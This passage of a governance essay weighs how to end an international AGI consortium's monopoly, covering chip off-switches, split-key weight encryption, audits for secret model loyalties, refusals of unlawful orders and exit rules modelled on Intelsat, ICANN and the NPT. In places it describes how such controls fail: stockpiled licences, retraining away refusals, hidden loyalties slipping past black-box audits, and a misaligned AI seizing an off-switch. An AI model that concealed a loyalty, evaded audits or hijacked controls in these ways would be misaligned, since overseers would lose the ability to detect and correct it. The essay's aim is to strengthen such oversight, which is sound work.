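This approach would preserve laboratories, chips and experienced staff outside the consortium, even if the consortium broke its promises. But the consortium would still hold the capability most likely to produce a runaway lead. A company might also fine-tune a permitted model into a forbidden one, a risk the proposal acknowledges.

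By 2026 it had become difficult to decide what the narrow ban should cover. METR found that general-purpose models had already sped up AI research at Anthropic, so a strict reading would cover the kind of model that companies now sell to programmers. A looser reading would protect better against entrenchment but less well against misalignment, because it would let outsiders work close to the most dangerous capability.

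### Data centres and kill switches

The Intelsat for AGI plan, a work in progress by one researcher, relies more on physical control. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in the other eight countries. The leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

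These measures are meant to stop the United States from creating AGI with its partners' help and then taking full control of the data centres. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the plan lets the US run the project day to day and gives its partners real influence over only a few decisions. The switches would give those partners a fallback if the US ignored them. They would also work against a director or faction that had captured the project's management, if enough founders noticed in time.

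The number of founders who must agree to a shutdown matters a great deal. Suppose each of the nine has a 50% chance of recognising a real emergency and being willing to act, and a 3% chance each year of wanting a shutdown for a bad reason, such as winning a trade dispute. If their choices are independent, the results are as follows.

| Founders needed for a shutdown | Chance of stopping a real takeover | Chance of a wrongful shutdown each year |
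|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 24% |
| 3 | 91% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 25% | Under 0.001% |

Requiring three founders works far better here than requiring one or six. The real differences would be smaller because allies often act together, but a two-thirds rule that makes sense for releasing a model would still be a poor rule for stopping one.

A switch that depends on sending a signal has an obvious flaw, because whoever holds the chips can disconnect them. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission. Each chip would contain thousands of small security circuits, and each circuit would work as follows:

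1. It generates a random number and sends it out to whoever authorises the chip's use.
2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number, using a secret key.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the circuit blocks a function that the chip needs.

An attacker would have to defeat most of these circuits without damaging the chip. Petrie calculates that 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Several independent founders could hold the key jointly. The consortium would then need their continuing consent, and they could stop it by doing nothing.

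Petrie's design is mainly meant to resist a well-funded private group, such as a secret billion-dollar project. A rebellious consortium would be a much stronger opponent because it would hold the chips and have the world's best AI to study them. It might also stockpile licences or have a factory make chips without the circuits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also warns that hackers or a misaligned AI could take over the off-switch.

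Leaders may also become unwilling to use the switch even if it works. If hospitals, banks and armies depend on the consortium's models, shutting down the data centres could kill people in the countries that ordered it. The treaty could reduce this problem by requiring essential services to keep a backup, perhaps one of the older models whose weights buyers already hold.

### Splitting the weights

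The Intelsat for AGI plan would also encrypt the model weights and distribute parts to the founding members. Two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree to decrypt them, so any four could block decryption. Forethought proposes this only "if technically feasible".

Splitting a key among several people relies on well-established mathematics. Suppose the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and two people each hold one point on the line. Together they can work out the key, because two points determine a line. Neither can do so alone, because a line through a single point could have any slope. A six-of-nine rule uses a curve that takes six points to determine, and each of the nine founders holds one point.

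A conventional computer has to decrypt a model to run it, so once six founders have unlocked the weights, the people who control the machines may be able to copy them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a related system in which chips encrypt the weights during training and several parties must approve their release. Researchers inside the project could still train and test the model, and according to the proposal, locking the weights does not prevent misuse there. Split keys would therefore do more to prevent theft or unauthorised release than to stop a faction from using the model inside the consortium's own laboratories.

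*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes ways to extend control to the running of models. Developers could encrypt the weights so that only particular chips could decrypt them. They could also split the model so that an internationally monitored data centre performed a small but crucial part of every calculation, such as one layer of the network. The rest of the model would be useless without that data centre, so its hosts could veto the model's use. But a consortium that held everything else could probably train a replacement for the missing layer, which would end the veto.

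Computing directly on encrypted data would be a more complete solution. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) reports that three sites jointly fitted a statistical model this way. No site could decrypt the results without the other two, and the answers matched an ordinary calculation to within about two trillionths. But that model had only a few coefficients, while a frontier AI model has an enormous number of weights and must answer quickly.

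### Checking whom the AI serves

Control over data centres would not help the founders much if their AI advisers were secretly loyal to the consortium's director. Forethought's coup study recommends giving independent auditors access to the model's internals, its training data, and the training code with its change history. Different teams would handle different stages of development, so that nobody could insert a secret loyalty alone.

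Results so far suggest that outsiders need this deep access. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small models to secretly favour a politician. Auditors who could only question the models detected nothing unless they knew which politician to ask about, while checks of the training data did better. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviours and found that detection rates varied greatly with the training method. Models trained on demonstrations were harder to audit than those trained on artificial documents, and training a model not to confess could make detection harder still. A consortium that wanted to hide a loyalty could choose the training method that is hardest to audit.

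There is still some time to improve the tests. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judge that current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme persistently for someone they secretly serve. They also consider data and model auditing significantly underdeveloped, and doubt that market incentives alone will fix this.

Auditors need the consortium's permission to examine its models, but an audit can still offer some protection if the consortium later shuts them out. The auditors can compute a digital fingerprint of an approved model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and store it in several countries. An army that runs the model on its own machines can then check that it has the version the auditors examined. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty the model already had when it was audited.

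If the auditors' AI tools came from the consortium, the tools could share the loyalty they were meant to detect. Older model weights held by member states would help, since a faction that later took over the consortium could not alter those copies. These older models would be weaker than the one being audited, but the member states would have better reason to trust them.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

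Forethought recommends training AI staff to obey the law. They could then refuse to help with a coup, as the human employees they replace might have done. Forethought also recommends that they refuse to help anyone bypass security, and that they alert independent people if someone asks. In its draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI, the rules for the project's AI would also forbid loyalty to any single country or person.

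An international consortium would have to decide whose laws its AI systems obey. A request that is legal in one member state may be a crime in another, and the consortium might be immune from both states' laws. Forethought points out that some steps towards a coup may be legal, and that harmful work can look innocent when split into smaller tasks. For example, finding a weakness in a computer system is the first step in both fixing and attacking it. The coup study therefore recommends keeping logs and reviewing patterns of use over many sessions.

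The greater weakness is that whoever can retrain the AI can remove its refusals. Technical staff routinely fine-tune models, and alignment researchers sometimes need models without the usual safeguards to study bad behaviour. The consortium could require several people to approve access to such models, but a director who controlled those people, or had replaced them with AI, could get around the rule. The refusals would therefore last only while someone else controlled retraining. If the founders held the chip licences, they could make independent supervision of retraining a condition of renewal.

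### What exists so far

The measures that would best survive a consortium's refusal to cooperate are mostly not the ones that are ready to use.

| Measure | Effect if the consortium stops cooperating | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private firms adapt and sell its models | Lasts only for models whose weights the firms hold | Common commercial practice, untested with a monopolist |
| Cheap API access | Ends at once | Common commercial practice, untested with a monopolist |
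| Sale of older weights | Buyers keep what they have | Some companies release weights voluntarily |
| Ban on dangerous capabilities only | Outside laboratories carry on | Proposal |
| Data centres in several countries | Hosts can cut the power or send in police | Possible with existing technology |
| Off-switches inside chips | Chips stop when their licences run out | Circuit designs without a working prototype |
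| Weights that six of nine founders must unlock | Protects locked models but not running ones | Joint decryption works for small statistical models |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | End, but fingerprints remain | Tests on models with planted behaviours |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Lasts until someone retrains it | Developers train models to refuse other harmful requests |

Ansari's April 2026 review rates on-site inspections and export controls as usable now, and joint cryptographic approval of training runs as speculative, with no prototype. Off-switches and similar hardware would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and about 4 more years to spread widely, or 5.5 to 8 years in all. A consortium could equip a few new data centres sooner than the whole market could change its chips. Even so, the switches might arrive only near the end of a monopoly that should last about eight years.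 The founders' control over chip supply could weaken in the meantime if more countries learned to make advanced chips.

Politics may delay them further. Ansari expects many states to reject remote shutdown because it would give whoever controlled it so much power over them, and nobody has yet designed in detail a system that shares this control among countries. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes an American bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of models that cost at least $100 million to train, which would give control to a single government. Even tracking where chips are, a much milder measure, is contentious. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Nvidia representatives told a congressman that tracking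 was feasible, while the industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". In November 2026 the tracking rules were still a bill.

States should therefore base the exit standard on safeguards that already work. Suppose the entrenchment hazard is 5% a year now and will fall to 1% once better safeguards are in place. Opening at the best date without those safeguards gives an expected loss of 26%. Waiting for them reduces the loss to 21% if they arrive after three years, but raises it to 30% if they take six. A consortium that asks for more time because better safeguards are coming should have to show that they will arrive soon.

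## Rules for ending exclusivity, and how similar rules have worked

Choosing the right level of risk for ending the monopoly achieves little if the treaty lets someone postpone the decision forever. Nobody has ended a monopoly on frontier AI, but since 1945 governments have tried at least four kinds of rule for ending or sharing control of other important technologies.

| Arrangement | Rule | Planned date | Outcome |
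|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat's interim agreements (1964) | Members must negotiate new terms | 1 January 1970 | New terms took effect in February 1973 |
| US stewardship of core internet functions (1998) | Handover on conditions | 30 September 2000 | Handover in October 2016 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | Vote on renewal after 25 years | 1995 | Members made the treaty permanent |
| Baruch Plan for atomic energy (1946) | Agreed sequence of steps | None | States never adopted it |

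### Intelsat's promise to renegotiate

Intelsat, an international organisation, owned and ran the first global communications satellite system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States wanted such a system because it was losing the space race, hoped to win over developing countries before the Soviet Union did, and expected the telephone company AT&T to build a network mainly for rich countries if the government did nothing. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, Comsat, to build the system with other nations.

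The founding members signed interim agreements in August 1964. The annex to the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives Comsat, the American member, 61% of the votes, slightly more than the 60.1% in Forethought's history. Britain had the next largest share, 8.4%. Later members could take at most 17% between them, so Comsat's share could never fall below half. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the choice of satellites, needed Comsat's votes plus 12.5 percentage points from other members. Comsat also managed the system.

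The other members accepted these terms because they were temporary. A 1964 briefing in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues* observed that American bargaining power might peak in the early years, when no other Western country could launch communications satellites. It predicted that the Europeans would demand assurances about the final structure in return for letting Comsat run the interim one. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans wanted to settle the permanent terms later, and the Americans were content to dominate the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite.

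The interim agreement required Intelsat's governing committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the US to call a conference within three months of the report. Members would aim to have new terms in force by 1 January 1970. The new terms had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union and give all parties a chance to help set policy. But the agreement also kept the interim terms in force until new ones replaced them, so any delay prolonged American control.

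The Intelsat talks took 27 months. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), Washburn, who became chief American negotiator, recalls that Leonard Marks, the delegation's first chairman, hoped to finish in one meeting and that President Nixon expected a deal by the end of 1969. The US wanted Comsat to remain the manager "at least for the present", in the words of the briefing paper *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, and it opposed any regional satellite systems outside Intelsat. Japan and Australia offered a compromise in 1970, and the conference agreed on a text in May 1971.

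The US could still have blocked the result. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) required two-thirds of the interim members, together holding two-thirds of the shares, to approve the new terms, and the US alone held more than half the shares. Washburn thinks Comsat's managers gave way because they saw change as inevitable. The organisation grew from 69 member countries to 79 during the talks.

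The US also needed those countries' cooperation, because a global telephone network is of little use if other countries refuse to build ground stations or set aside radio frequencies for it. An AGI consortium would depend on outsiders much less, since it could train its models and use AI systems in its members' economies without customers in non-member states.

The 1973 terms reduced American power. No governor on Intelsat's board could cast more than 40% of the votes, whatever share that governor's country held. The board could pass an important decision with two-thirds of the weighted votes from at least four governors, or with the support of all but three governors regardless of their shares. The US could therefore no longer block such a decision alone and needed three other governors to join it. Comsat kept its management role for six more years under a fixed-term contract.

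### How competition ended Intelsat's monopoly

Renegotiation changed who governed Intelsat, but Intelsat kept its near-monopoly on international satellite communications. Members that wanted a separate international system had to consult Intelsat first, so that it could judge whether the new system would cause it "significant economic harm". Washburn says the negotiators argued for a long time about penalties for ignoring an unfavourable finding. They agreed that findings would only be recommendations.

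A recommendation can still have force if allies of the body that made it control something essential. According to the State Department, in talks about launching European satellites the US offered a launch assurance that would apply if Intelsat had made no negative finding, regardless of how the US had voted. Europe had no suitable launcher of its own at the time. A consortium whose members controlled the supply of AI chips could give its recommendations the same practical force after its exclusivity had legally ended.

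The loophole eventually worked against Intelsat. The United States had once insisted on a single system, but in 1984 President Reagan declared that the national interest required separate international satellite systems, and promised to consult Intelsat about them (*Presidential Determination No. 85*, Reagan Library). The first launches by a commercial rival with global ambitions came in 1988, according to *Telecommunications* (Hecker, 2005), a statement to Congress on behalf of its audit office.

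No satellite agreement restricted fibre-optic cables, and GAO's earlier report *Competition in International Satellite Communications* found that competition for telephone traffic came mainly from these cables, because rules largely kept separate American satellite systems out of that business.

Rivals complained that Intelsat had legal immunity and often paid no tax. Many of its part-owners were also national regulators who decided whether rivals could enter a market. In 2000 Congress tied Intelsat's American licences to privatisation, which Intelsat's own decision-makers already wanted because governments were too slow to reach decisions together. Intelsat became a private company in July 2001, 37 years after the interim agreements. Even then, some people in the industry told Hecker's office that customers might stay with Intelsat out of habit or because replacing their equipment would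 be expensive.

An AGI ban would forbid the kind of competition that weakened Intelsat's monopoly. The nearest equivalent of fibre-optic cable would be a way to build powerful AI without a large training run, and MAGIC would lower its compute threshold to prevent that. The US also made its Intelsat bargain expecting its lead to shrink, and Forethought notes that it might be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance were growing. Privatisation would also be a strange way to end an AGI monopoly, since it could transfer the world's most powerful AI to a few shareholders.

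### Handing over core internet functions

Internet names work because computers all over the world consult the same master list, whose top level is called the root zone. In the 1990s the US government had authority over this list. In June 1998 the Commerce Department announced that it would hand management of the list to a new non-profit organisation, preferably before 2000 and by 30 September 2000 at the latest. The new organisation, ICANN, soon took over the daily work, but the department kept the power to approve changes to the root zone. In 2005 the US government declared that it would keep that power, and it gave no end date.

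The US government changed course in 2014, the year after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance had damaged trust in the US as a steward. ICANN and other technical bodies had called for faster internationalisation. The Commerce Department said any handover plan must have broad support, keep the system secure, stable and open, and meet the needs of its users. It would not accept a replacement led by governments. Internet engineers, companies and civil society groups spent about two years on a plan, which included new ways to hold ICANN's board to account. Congress restricted spending on the transition, and four states asked a court to block the handover, but the government's contract with ICANN lapsed on 1 October 2016.

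The US wrote the conditions and judged whether others had met them, and it faced no penalty for missing its own deadline by 16 years. Outsiders had some leverage, because the root zone has authority only while network operators choose to use it. If enough operators had switched to another list, or if governments had moved the work to a United Nations body, the American role would have become meaningless. States under an AGI ban could not switch to another developer, because the treaty would have outlawed every other developer.

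The delay also did fairly little damage, since the US mostly left ICANN alone and its supervisory role gave the US no growing technological lead. The 2016 handover ended that supervision but created no competition, and ICANN still coordinates the single root zone. The equivalent for an AGI consortium would be for the member states to stop overseeing it while it kept its monopoly, which would make entrenchment more likely.

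### A vote that made a treaty permanent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognised five nuclear powers, and all its other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, all members committed to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. After 25 years, a conference would decide by a majority of the parties whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but it could not simply let the treaty expire.

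States without nuclear weapons held nearly all the votes in 1995. They could have renewed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for five years at a time and made each renewal depend on progress towards disarmament. But many wanted the treaty to be permanent because it also restrained their neighbours, and the US and its allies lobbied hard for permanence. The conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a formal vote. In exchange, the non-nuclear states got stronger reviews every five years, a goal of completing a nuclear test ban by 1996, and a resolution supporting a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. States adopted the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East zone has not been created.

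By agreeing at the conference to renew the treaty indefinitely, the non-nuclear states gave up their best source of leverage in return for promises. An AGI treaty could avoid this by not offering indefinite renewal as an option. Consortium members might be even more tempted to choose it than the non-nuclear states were, because they would be voting to keep their own privilege.

The comparison is too reassuring in one respect, because the five nuclear powers were rivals who could deter one another, whereas an exclusive consortium would have no equal. It is too gloomy in another, because the 1995 vote prolonged a ban on weapons that hardly anyone wants to see spread and left every non-nuclear state free to develop civilian nuclear power. An indefinite AGI monopoly would cover the technology behind much of the world's economy. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can also withdraw on three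 months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003. If an AGI treaty had such a clause, a state could buy chips as a member in good standing and then leave to use them.

### Who goes first

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors. The plan is the closest historical parallel to an exclusive AGI consortium. The US, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once an effective system of control, including punishments for violators, was operating. No country could veto those punishments.

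Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which an agreement would ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, with controls to follow. Each side wanted the other to take the larger risk first. Under the American plan, the Soviet leaders would have had to open their country to inspectors and give up their own bomb programme while the US still had bombs. The Soviet plan required the US to destroy its bombs before anyone could verify that the Soviets were not building any. The Soviet Union also objected to giving up the veto. It may never have intended to stop its programme, and it tested a bomb in 1949.

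The US could have delayed disarmament under the Baruch Plan by insisting that the controls were not yet good enough. The Soviet Union had leverage because it could refuse to join and build a bomb anyway. Under an established AGI ban, outsiders would already have given up their own programmes, so they would be in the position that Soviet leaders refused to accept, without that leverage if the consortium delayed ending its monopoly.

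States would face the same quarrel at the end of an AGI monopoly. The consortium might insist that outsiders install monitoring in their data centres before it released any models or methods, and the outsiders might insist on receiving the models first. Small, matching steps would limit what either side could lose. For instance, the consortium could release a method for one older generation of models as soon as inspectors had certified the first few data centres. The treaty should set out the order of these steps at the start, while the future outsiders still have programmes they can refuse to give up.

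### The terms of "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's proposed treaty borrows Intelsat's weighted votes and its promise to renegotiate. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founding members 15% between them. Countries in good standing would share another 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or amending the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes.

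A two-thirds rule usually protects small members. Here it would also let the US block any change to the treaty, including one that ended the monopoly, because all the other members together would have at most 48% of the vote. The US and the other eight founders would together have 67%, just enough to pass anything without the rest of the world.

The US might not even need the other founders. If nobody had yet bought the last 23% of the equity, or if companies without votes had bought all of it, only 77% of the equity would carry votes. The US's 52% would then give it 67.5% of the votes, more than two-thirds. In Forethought's summary of the plan, two-thirds of the founding members must also agree, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty text omits that condition. Later drafts should restore it.

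The whole arrangement would be interim, and members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of AGI being developed or by 2045, whichever came sooner. In its note on world government, Forethought argues for such a limit on the grounds that designing good institutions for a world with AGI is very hard, and that people will do it better after more thought and with help from advanced AI. This is a good reason not to settle everything now, but the consortium would own the AI that advised on the consortium's own powers.

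The five-year period might also start late. The draft defines AGI as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can, with an expert committee to settle doubtful cases. A system could automate AI research, and so rapidly increase the project's lead, while it was still too expensive for many ordinary jobs. The five years would then begin only after the most dangerous growth in the project's power was well under way. Starting the period when AI first automates most AI research would be safer, but the committee would need access to the project's internal records to recognise that moment.

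The draft has no rule for what happens if members miss the deadline. If the interim terms continued, as Intelsat's did, the US could keep its 52% by failing to agree. If the treaty lapsed instead, the ban on outside development might end immediately, even if alignment were still unsolved. "Definitive arrangements" could also mean a new voting system for the same monopoly. The treaty would have to address the end of exclusivity separately and set a default in case members don't agree on it.

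### Evidence, a date, or both

An evidence-only rule keeps the monopoly until the misalignment risk of opening falls to a set level. A date-only rule ends it on a fixed day regardless of the risk. A combined rule can end it when the risk reaches that level or the date arrives, whichever comes first. The table compares the three rules using the earlier threshold model. It assumes a starting misalignment risk of 30%, an entrenchment hazard of 1% a year, and that misalignment and entrenchment would be equally bad. The percentages show the expected loss as a share of the loss from a misalignment catastrophe.

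| Yearly rate of alignment progress | Evidence only: open at 3.8% risk | Date only: open after 8 years | Combined: 3.8% risk, or 12 years at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | 8% | 6% |
| 25% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 5% | 36% | 26% | 26% |
| None | Never opens | 35% | 38% |

The evidence-only rule tends to prolong exclusivity, especially when research is slow. At a rate of 5% a year, the monopoly would last 41 years. The rule also rewards a consortium for hiding good results, since only those results can end its monopoly.

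A fixed date removes that reward. Outsiders can also plan for it by ordering chips and hiring staff, which makes them more likely to be able to compete. The main danger is that the monopoly will end too early, because the date arrives even if researchers have learned nothing. If research goes unexpectedly well, the monopoly instead continues for years after a solution is found. The consortium may also race to extend its lead before the deadline.

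The combined rule does nearly as well as the better of the other two in every row of the table, but this result depends on the assumed entrenchment hazard. If that hazard were only 0.1% a year and research progressed at 5%, the expected loss would be about 8% under the evidence-only rule, 17% under the combined rule and 21% under the fixed date. States that trust their safeguards should therefore set a later final date. They should also word the rule carefully, because a treaty that requires good evidence *and* a minimum number of years tends to prolong exclusivity, while one that requires good evidence *or* a maximum number of years carries some risk of ending it too early.

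#### A standard that loosens with time

With a fixed final date, the rule changes sharply from one day to the next. States could instead raise the risk they accept in steps. Suppose the limit on misalignment risk is 2% for the first five years, 4% until year ten, 8% until year fifteen and 16% after that. If research progresses at 25% a year, the monopoly ends after about eight years. At 10% it ends after 13 years, and at 5% after 15 years, when the risk is 14%.

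Intelsat had a small rule of this kind. If its committee could not agree on certain decisions within 60 days, the support needed beyond the American votes fell from 12.5 points to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, enough to pass a decision with the United States, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever. Intelsat's rule helped its dominant member, the United States, whereas a similar rule in an AGI treaty should help whoever wants to end the monopoly.

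In the threshold model, slow research justifies a looser standard, though accepting more danger because research has failed sounds perverse. A loosening standard also gives the consortium less reason to drag out its safety work, because delay no longer preserves the monopoly indefinitely. However, members that want an early opening would have less reason to fund that work, since they could wait for the limit to rise.

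The schedule favours prolonged exclusivity early on and premature opening later. Premature opening could do serious harm if better safeguards had meanwhile made the monopoly much less dangerous. The treaty could let a large majority freeze the limit for a year at a time if independent reviewers found that the entrenchment hazard had fallen. Even this schedule needs a final decision, because if research made no progress, the risk would stay at 30%, above the highest limit, and the monopoly would never end.

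### Who has to prove what

Who bears the burden of proof can decide whether the monopoly ends, even if everyone accepts the same limit on misalignment risk. Suppose the limit is 4%, and a panel concludes that the risk from ending the monopoly is between 2% and 10%. The range includes 4%, so neither side can prove its case. The monopoly therefore continues if those who want to end it must prove that the risk is below 4%, and ends if the consortium must prove that the risk is above 4%.

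Placing the burden of proof on those who want to end exclusivity favours prolonging it, and outsiders would struggle to meet that burden because only the consortium can examine its systems. Placing the burden on the consortium favours opening too early, but the consortium has the evidence it would need to produce.

A sensible treaty could shift the burden of proof on a set date. For the first few years, when alignment is least likely to be solved and the consortium's lead is still small, anyone who wanted to end exclusivity would have to justify doing so. After that, the consortium would have to justify each extension by showing that ending exclusivity was still too dangerous and that another term would reduce the danger by more than it added to the risk of entrenchment. If the consortium withheld an experiment's results from reviewers, they should assume that the results weakened its case.

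This would not stop a determined consortium from training a model to misbehave, presenting the results as a natural failure to frighten reviewers, and asking for two more years of exclusivity. Reviewers would need to reproduce such failures with their own staff and access to the training records. They should also be wary after the burden had moved, because companies waiting to enter the market would then benefit from casting doubt on real warnings.

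### A supermajority to extend

In most international organisations, existing arrangements stay in place unless a large majority votes to change them. An exit clause can reverse this, so that the monopoly ends unless a large majority votes to extend it.

In an invented example, nine founders vote on whether to open. Each has a 70% chance of voting to open if alignment is solved and a 20% chance if it is not, and their votes are independent.

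| Rule | Chance of opening if alignment is solved | Chance of opening if it is unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Six votes needed to end the monopoly | 73% | 0.3% |
| Five votes decide | 90% | 2% |
| Six votes needed to extend the monopoly | 97% | 9% |

Requiring a supermajority to end the monopoly makes it more likely to last too long, and requiring one to extend it makes it more likely to end too early. Allies tend to vote together, so the choice of rule would make less difference than the table implies. But the figures are for a single vote in which members vote honestly. If several members profit from the monopoly, they are less likely to vote to end it even when alignment is solved, and requiring six votes for each extension helps correct for that bias.

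The length of each extension matters as much as the majority required to approve it. If extensions last two years and each vote has a 90% chance of passing, the monopoly will continue for another 18 years on average, compared with two years if each vote has a 50% chance. Renewals can become routine, so the treaty could require a larger majority each time, for example six of nine founders for the first extension, seven for the second and eight for the third.

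Weighted voting complicates this. If extending the monopoly required two-thirds of the votes, the US, with 52%, could no longer keep it in place by refusing to agree to a change. But the US could end the monopoly by itself by voting against an extension, and it might do so if it wanted to continue alone with the half of the consortium's data centres already on its territory. As Intelsat's 1973 rules suggest, the treaty could cap the largest member's votes and also count how many members vote each way, so that no single government could prolong or end the monopoly.

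Non-members would also need a say, because they would suffer most from entrenched power and would gain nothing from the consortium's privileges. An extension could require the consent of a majority of non-member countries in good standing. The consortium must not be able to withdraw that status shortly before a vote. Under the draft treaty, members decide a country's standing by a two-thirds vote, so they could keep their critics from voting.

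If a vote to extend exclusivity fails but national laws still forbid training runs outside the consortium, the monopoly continues. Each member should therefore give its own ban and export controls the same expiry date as the treaty, so that they lapse unless its parliament renews them.

### Opening in stages

Most of these rules lead to one large decision that is frightening to make and hard to reverse. States could divide it into smaller ones. They might first license two or three outside laboratories to build systems somewhat weaker than the consortium's, under close inspection. They could then raise the capability limit and license more developers, and finally remove the limit.

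The value of opening in stages depends on what the early stages would reveal. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the consortium's alignment method fails when other developers use it, and that a full opening would then have a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. Opening fully at once would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that a year of licensed development would have a 70% chance of exposing the flaw if it exists, and a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in the process. The risk of catastrophe from misalignment would fall to about 3.3%. Even after adding 1% for another year of entrenchment risk, the staged opening would be less than half as dangerous. If the trial had only a 10% chance of exposing the flaw, the staged opening would have no advantage.

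Success at an early stage may prove little about the next one, because a method can work on weaker systems and fail on stronger ones. The consortium could use that argument to stop the process halfway. The few licensed laboratories outside the consortium would then depend on it for permission to grow, and governments might feel they had already dealt with the monopoly.

When nobody can agree on the next step, the default rule determines whether staging favours premature opening or prolonged exclusivity. If each stage needs fresh approval, the process may stall at any of them, as the internet handover did for 16 years, whereas stages that begin automatically unless a large majority objects may open the field sooner than the evidence justifies. The default could differ between stages. Early stages, where a failure would probably be survivable, could begin automatically, and the final removal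 of the limit could require positive evidence from the laboratories already operating. By then the consortium would no longer be the only source of that evidence, and if it blocked the last stage, the licensed laboratories would still give outsiders some ability to compete.
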